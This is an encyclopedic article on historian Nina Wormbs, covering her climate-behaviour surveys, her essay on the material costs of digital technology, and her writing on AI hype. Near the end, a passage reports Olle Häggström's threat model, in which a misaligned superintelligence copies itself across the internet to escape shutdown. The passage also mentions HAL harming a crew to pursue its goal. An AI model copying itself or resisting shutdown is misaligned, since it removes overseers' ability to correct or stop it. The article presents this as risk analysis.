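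Comparing oneself with somebody worse was also common. *Tankestrukturer som hindrar omställning* (Wolrath Söderberg 2021), a report for a Swedish parliamentary committee on environmental goals, describes 13 such thought structures. Wolrath Söderberg drew on the project's two surveys and on ideas she had developed with Wormbs. One thought structure is the claim that a single person's emissions are a drop in the ocean. She points out that this claim works because so many people do the same thing, whereas nobody today would get much sympathy for saying "but I'm the only one who regularly dumps diesel in the canal". Another is that technology will save us. Her examples also include the idea that technology has an inevitable direction, which Wormbs had criticised in her essays on digital television.

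Some of these excuses are partly true. Someone in a town without a railway can reasonably say, "The system has to change, not me". In KTH's *Excuses we make for harming the climate*, Wormbs answers that lifestyle and social structure "should not be pitted against each other", because people influence one another and their engagement can make political change legitimate. Her argument is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

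The survey has other limits. The respondents chose to take part, and all saw themselves as people with sustainable values, so the answers show which arguments people use but not how common those arguments are among Swedes in general. It is also unclear how much the arguments matter. If people first decide to fly and then look for a reason, as dissonance theory suggests, they may find another if someone refutes the first. Wolrath Söderberg replies that an excuse stops working once others no longer accept it, and cites earlier studies in which people became more inclined to act when the gap between their knowledge and their behaviour grew harder to ignore.

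### People who stopped flying

Respondents most often noticed this gap in themselves when it came to flying, and Sweden was having a heated debate about *flygskam*, "flight shame". So the researchers ran a second survey, for people who had stopped flying or drastically cut back because of climate change. It was open from 29 May to 12 August 2019, and they posted it on Twitter and in Facebook groups such as We Stay on the Ground. After removing incomplete answers, they had 875 responses, and 673 people had described in their own words how the change came about.

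*Knowledge, Fear, and Conscience* (Wormbs and Wolrath Söderberg, 2021) reports that four out of five respondents ticked knowledge as a reason. Often they had known the facts for years before an event made them feel real. One respondent had travelled to Bangladesh for work and met people who would probably be hit much harder by rising seas. Others mentioned the forest fires and dry wells of the Swedish summer of 2018, or a climate calculator that showed how large a share of their emissions came from flying. Many wanted to be able to look their children or grandchildren in the eye, and some had rediscovered that they liked trains. Greta Thunberg was the most influential role model.

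Two results went against common opinion. Few respondents mentioned shame, though many wrote about guilt and conscience. Fear had moved many of them to act, although climate communicators are often advised that fear makes people passive. Wormbs and Wolrath Söderberg caution that this does not show that alarmist messages work, since the fear they found came from understanding how serious the problem was.

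The result on shame is the weaker of the two. The researchers recruited respondents in groups that support people who give up flying, and We Stay on the Ground deliberately avoids shaming anyone. People who have already stopped flying also have less to be ashamed of. nordics.info's *Flygskam / Flight shame* points out that conscience and social pressure are hard to separate. Wormbs and Wolrath Söderberg acknowledge that respondents may have reconstructed their motives afterwards, and that the list of ready-made reasons they saw first may have influenced what they then wrote.

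The result on knowledge also has a problem. The second survey reached only people who had changed their behaviour, while many people in the first knew much the same things and flew anyway. Wormbs and Wolrath Söderberg explain the difference by saying that knowledge has to become insight. But if acting is the only sign of insight, insight does not explain why people acted. The specific triggers are more useful because researchers can check whether, for instance, a climate calculator changes what its users do.

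Wormbs has also asked the same questions about academics, who fly a great deal. With Wolrath Söderberg and the KTH researcher Elina Eriksson, she wrote a chapter on how scholars reason about air travel, which KTH lists as "Exceptionalism and Evasion".

Later projects moved from explaining inaction towards finding out what might end it. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg foundation funded one on social engagement in the climate transition and "how arguments work in a social context", Jonsson announced in *Newsletter from the Division of Science, Technology and Environment*. In April 2025, according to KTH, Wormbs was working on "Abstain", which tests earlier findings about inertia and behaviour change. Wolrath Söderberg leads that project with money from the Swedish Energy Agency. Wormbs was also leading "Together", a project on what it takes for people to engage collectively in the climate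 transition.

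## Professor, teacher and commentator on digitalisation and AI

Wormbs became professor of the history of technology at KTH in late 2019, a few months after closing her survey of people who had stopped flying. The pandemic delayed the celebration, so she did not give her inaugural lecture, "Without a title", until 24 November 2022. In KTH's invitation, *Without a title* (2022), her colleagues promised that the lecture would be interesting and suggested that it might touch on the history of information infrastructure.

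The following month, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences elected her as one of 39 new fellows. KTH reported that the academy's president, Tuula Teeri, highlighted digitalisation and sustainable development as areas the new fellows would strengthen. Wormbs has sat on KTH's Faculty Council since July 2019 and is on the faculty of Digital Futures, a research centre for digital technology. She was on the board of the Nobel Museum from 2011 to 2019 and has advised Sweden's Royal Library and its Agency for Accessible Media.

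Wormbs lists 24 courses on her profile page, in roles from examiner to assistant. She teaches on "Artificial Intelligence and Sustainable Development", runs "The Climate Crisis as a Societal Problem" and examines "Science Goes Fiction", a course on science fiction, film and technological futures. She also teaches on the degree project in engineering physics, the subject of her own first degree.

Wormbs told KTH in April 2025 that historians there sometimes sum up what they do for such students as "wiser engineers". She reasoned that education can provide wisdom if it comes with developed judgement. The KTH Future Humanities Initiative, which has Wallenberg funding, is turning humanities research into parts of the university's degree programmes, with the start of KTH's third century in 2027 in mind. Wormbs has wanted this since at least 2011, when she and Sverker Sörlin published an article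 in *Svenska Dagbladet* whose title translates as "Engineers should read more humanities". An engineer who knows about the Nordsat quarrels will plausibly ask sooner whom a new system is for, but it would be hard to show that a course has this effect years later at work.

Her newspaper articles range more widely than her research. KTH lists joint articles from 2012 and 2013 calling for openness about control of the internet and about Swedish surveillance, one from 2020 on the drawbacks of remote work, and two from 2021 on Wikipedia. She argued in one of the Wikipedia articles that the state should not interfere with the encyclopedia, and asked in the other why it was still an arena for "the lads". A 2018 book chapter is titled "Nätet: Från hopp till hot" ("The Net: From Hope to Threat").

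### What the digital is made of

Wormbs's longest recent argument about digitalisation is her essay "Digital Materiality", one of six booklets in *After digitalisation* (2022), a yearbook from the research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond. Digital materiality means the metals, energy, labour and waste on which digital services depend, and Wormbs asks why people so easily forget them. The yearbook also includes essays on electronic identification, the growing number of meetings at work and the limits of AI.

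Wormbs starts with the telephone company Telenor, which in 2021 told Swedes to change their mobile phones and "be first into the future". She traces the idea that a new phone can deliver the future to the nineteenth century, when railways, the telegraph and later electric light changed people's lives quickly enough to suggest that progress comes mainly from science and technology. After the Second World War, governments invested in research on the assumption that it would lead to new technology and then to growth. People came to expect the same of digital technology, which seems to promise more than earlier technologies because computers work at every scale, from tiny devices to satellites. Her older term, the digital imperative, describes the pressure this expectation puts on politicians.

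Wormbs objects that people extend the cleanliness of the digital signal to a whole industry. The clean image of digital technology does have some basis. An analogue signal can take any value, so a small disturbance becomes part of the sound. A digital receiver only has to distinguish ones from zeros, and it can often correct its errors.

People also imagine that digital technology weighs nothing. A Swedish government commission put "wings" in the title of its 1994 report on information technology, and in 1995 the American technologist Nicholas Negroponte described the digital as weightless and free of friction. Today people pay for storage in "the cloud" without knowing where their files are. Politicians in northern Sweden, who compete for server halls by offering a cold climate and fossil-free electricity, see the halls as clean compared with the region's older industries. But Wormbs thinks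 the halls might eventually get people to discuss digital technology in terms of resources, power and jobs.

Wormbs also compares Moore's law, which describes how the number of components on a chip keeps doubling, with the graphs climate researchers use to show accelerating emissions and resource use since the war. She notes that people in the computer industry admire their exponential curve, whereas the 1972 report *Limits to Growth* used such curves for population and industry as a warning. The resemblance does not prove that computing caused the other increases, and she grants that the trends are hard to untangle.

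### From the mine to the scrap heap

The essay then turns to production. Phones contain many metals, including some rare earths, and these metals often come from China or Africa. Some come from large mines and others from holes in the ground where people, including children, work without protective equipment. Assembling electronics is also dangerous. In the 1970s and 1980s, factories in Silicon Valley poisoned the water, and workers suffered illnesses and miscarriages. Laws, unions and journalists forced changes there. Much production has since moved to countries with low wages and weak or banned unions, where Wormbs sees many signs that it is still hazardous.

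Her best example is the iPhone 6. Making one causes 50 to 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalents, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same effect. A normal year of use adds about 5 kilograms. Someone who keeps the phone for two years therefore causes 30 to 45 kilograms a year. Keeping it for four years lowers that to 17.5 to 25 kilograms, a cut of a little over 40 per cent. Wormbs notes that the battery is nearly worn out after two years, and replacing it would reduce the saving somewhat.

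These amounts are small next to a flight. By the figures Wormbs has used in her climate writing, a return trip from Stockholm to New York does as much harm to the climate as making 20 to 33 such phones. A video meeting that replaces the trip prevents far more harm than the equipment causes. She mentions such effects but does not quantify them, and the saving depends on whether people meet by video instead of travelling or in addition to it.

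Most emissions from information technology come from server halls and networks, according to a 2018 study Wormbs cites, and phone owners have little influence over these emissions. They are also hard for outsiders to measure. Researchers disagree about which parts of the network to include when they calculate the impact of streaming a film. Spotify does not publish its power consumption, so nobody outside the company can say whether streaming music is better for the climate than buying records. An e-book is better than a paper book only if the owner uses the tablet enough. Wormbs suspects that such answers are less widely known because "it depends" makes a poor headline.

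The rebound effect is the loss of an efficiency gain because cheaper use leads to more use. If a new engine halves the fuel a car needs per kilometre, an owner who drives as before saves 50 per cent. An owner who drives 20 per cent further saves 40 per cent, so the rebound effect has cancelled a fifth of the gain, and one who drives twice as far saves nothing. Wormbs gives the example of a household that buys lamps needing half the electricity and then installs two for every old one. The household gets more light and more waste but saves no energy.

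Wormbs uses the rebound effect and Jevons' paradox almost as synonyms. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described a more extreme case in 1865, in which efficient use made coal cheaper and total demand for it rose. The difference matters for policy, because a more efficient engine is still worth building if the rebound cancels only a fifth of the savings. Wormbs does not estimate how large the effect is for digital services, so her essay gives a reason to distrust promised savings but does not show that they disappear.

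She also saw the effect of easier shopping at her own cottage, when a lorry delivering a small parcel was so large that it risked getting stuck on the narrow gravel track leading there.

The chain ends in electronic waste. The world produced about 53.6 million tonnes in 2019, or 7.3 kilograms per person. While Wormbs wrote thirteen lines, an online counter she consulted rose by 177,834 kilograms, less than two minutes' worth of waste at the 2019 rate. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* later put the 2022 total at 62 million tonnes, about 16 per cent more than in 2019, or 7.8 kilograms per person.

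Wormbs also expected the digital sector's total environmental impact to rise considerably. The evidence on emissions is more mixed than on waste. Researchers at Ericsson and Telia estimated that the sector caused about 1.4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, roughly the same share as they had found for 2015, although data traffic had grown many times over. The two companies have an interest in the result, but their researchers also have access to the kind of company data that Wormbs says outsiders lack. But electricity use in data centres grew by about 12 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which expects it to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Her forecast looks more accurate for data centres than it did for the sector as a whole up to 2020.

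Wormbs concludes that no technology is sustainable in itself, because its sustainability depends on how people make, use and scrap it. She sees a paradox in the hope that new technology will save the climate, because the constant pursuit of new technology also uses up resources.

### AI as the newest future

Wormbs says little about AI in the essay, which she wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. She calls AI the latest technology on which people hang their hopes, a concept they use to "prop up almost every idea of tomorrow's world". The remark extends her criticism of words like "generation" and phrases like "digital cultural policy". If a plan sounds better because it includes AI, its supporters may not have to explain what the AI will do or why an older method would not be good enough. Wormbs is criticising the plans and leaves open whether AI itself works.

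She had treated the subject at length four years earlier. *Livet med AI* ("Life with AI"; Regårdh and Pehrsson, 2018), produced for the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, collected views on how AI might reshape society. Wormbs's chapter, "Om ny teknik för framtiden" ("On New Technology for the Future"), compares AI with nuclear power and space technology. Both seemed so important that people named their own time after them, the atomic age and the space age. In the 1950s, Ford sketched a car with a small reactor at the back, and toy shops sold atomic energy kits. Fears about new technology also recur. English textile workers protested against mechanised looms in the 1810s, and people worried about their jobs again when computers arrived in the 1950s. With AI, she writes, people also fear that machines will take over the world.

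The comparison helps counter the feeling that nothing like this has happened before, but it doesn't show that the fears are exaggerated. The promise of nuclear cars failed, but the fear of nuclear technology was justified because, as Wormbs points out, nuclear weapons did give people the means to destroy themselves.

Much of the chapter is about films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL nearly kills the whole crew because it does everything it can to achieve its programmed goal. In *Alien: Covenant* (2017), the makers of a newer android have removed its capacity to pursue its own goals, after that capacity had unwanted consequences in an earlier model. Wormbs calls this one of the central questions in AI. The operating systems in *Her* (2013) don't want to rule anyone, and they leave humans behind.

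She then asks who gets to discuss the real future. Forecasters often ask experts, who tend to represent interests that are already strong and so often predict more of what already exists. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation and became a target that chip companies worked towards. The same could happen with AI if enough investors and governments act on a prediction, although the reactor car shows that expectations alone are not enough.

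Wormbs suggests that institutions that assess technology for politicians could improve the discussion. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, and the British House of Lords had set up a committee on the economic, ethical and social consequences of AI. She also praises Sweden's government inquiries, which she considers formally independent and, at least historically, knowledgeable and thoughtful. Her own inquiry into digital radio is an awkward example, because the government had asked her how to make the switch, not why. An inquiry on AI with similar instructions would be little help to people who doubt they need the technology.

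The larger obstacle, in her view, is that anyone who hesitates looks like an opponent of progress, as with the digital imperative. She thinks a good discussion of AI should begin by remembering that societies turn down technology all the time and that most inventions never get further than a drawing or a patent. People should ask what they want a robot that washes old people to be like, and not only how old people will react to it. She writes that humans are, "so far", the ones who will build such robots.

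### Other Swedish views

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wrote about extreme risks in the same book. He agrees with Wormbs that people can and should steer technology, and compares its current development to driving with the accelerator down while watching only the speedometer. But he is much more specific about what could go wrong. A machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a goal that does not match human welfare. With internet access, it could copy itself to a thousand places, and switching it off would no longer work. In *2001*, the last surviving astronaut saves himself by disconnecting HAL. Häggström argues that nobody should count on getting that chance, so developers have to get the machine's goals right beforehand.

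History alone cannot answer this, because it depends on what future machines will be able to do. Häggström also raises a problem for Wormbs's point about turning technology down. He quotes an open letter from AI researchers, which he signed, warning that an arms race will follow if one major military power develops autonomous weapons. Sweden could keep FM radio whatever Norway did, but a country that declines a weapon is still exposed to its neighbours' weapons. Wormbs does not say in this chapter or in "Digital Materiality" how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, or which laws on AI she would support.

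Her KTH colleague Adam Wickberg, who works on environment and media, is more dismissive of such fears. In *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt*, Wickberg (2023) argues that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. Wormbs similarly remarks that interested parties often lead discussions of new technology, but she does not draw his conclusion. A company can gain from a warning that is true, and Häggström, a university mathematician, does not obviously benefit.

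Those who want Sweden to move faster usually worry instead that it will fall behind. *AI a responsibility and an opportunity for everyone*, a December 2024 post on the KTH president's blog about the roadmap of the government's AI Commission, argues that Sweden has what it needs but risks falling behind and must invest heavily. It adds that hundreds of KTH researchers already use AI every day in fields such as energy, transport and health. The post is not a reply to Wormbs, but "falling behind" is the sort of phrase she has criticised since 2007. Its defenders could answer that countries do compete for companies and researchers, and that a country can lose that competition even if technology does not follow a single path. They would still have to say which uses of AI deserve the money.

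Wormbs's later publications include "Människa / Cyborg" ("Human / Cyborg"), a 2025 essay for the magazine *Essä*. In her April 2025 interview with KTH about climate change, she expected the concepts of progress, sustainability and technology to be redefined, and said that knowledge of history, values and conflicts would help.

The next day KTH published *A critical eye can make AI better* (2025), an interview with another colleague, Lina Rahm, who had commented on a draft of "Digital Materiality". Rahm describes a library robot meant to make children love books and practise reading aloud. It needed a lot of manual work from staff, although its promoters had presented it as self-sufficient. She says developers rarely ask teachers which parts of their job they would like to automate, and sometimes end up adapting the teacher to the machine. Wormbs had used a similar example in 2018, a household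 robot that helps children with their homework.
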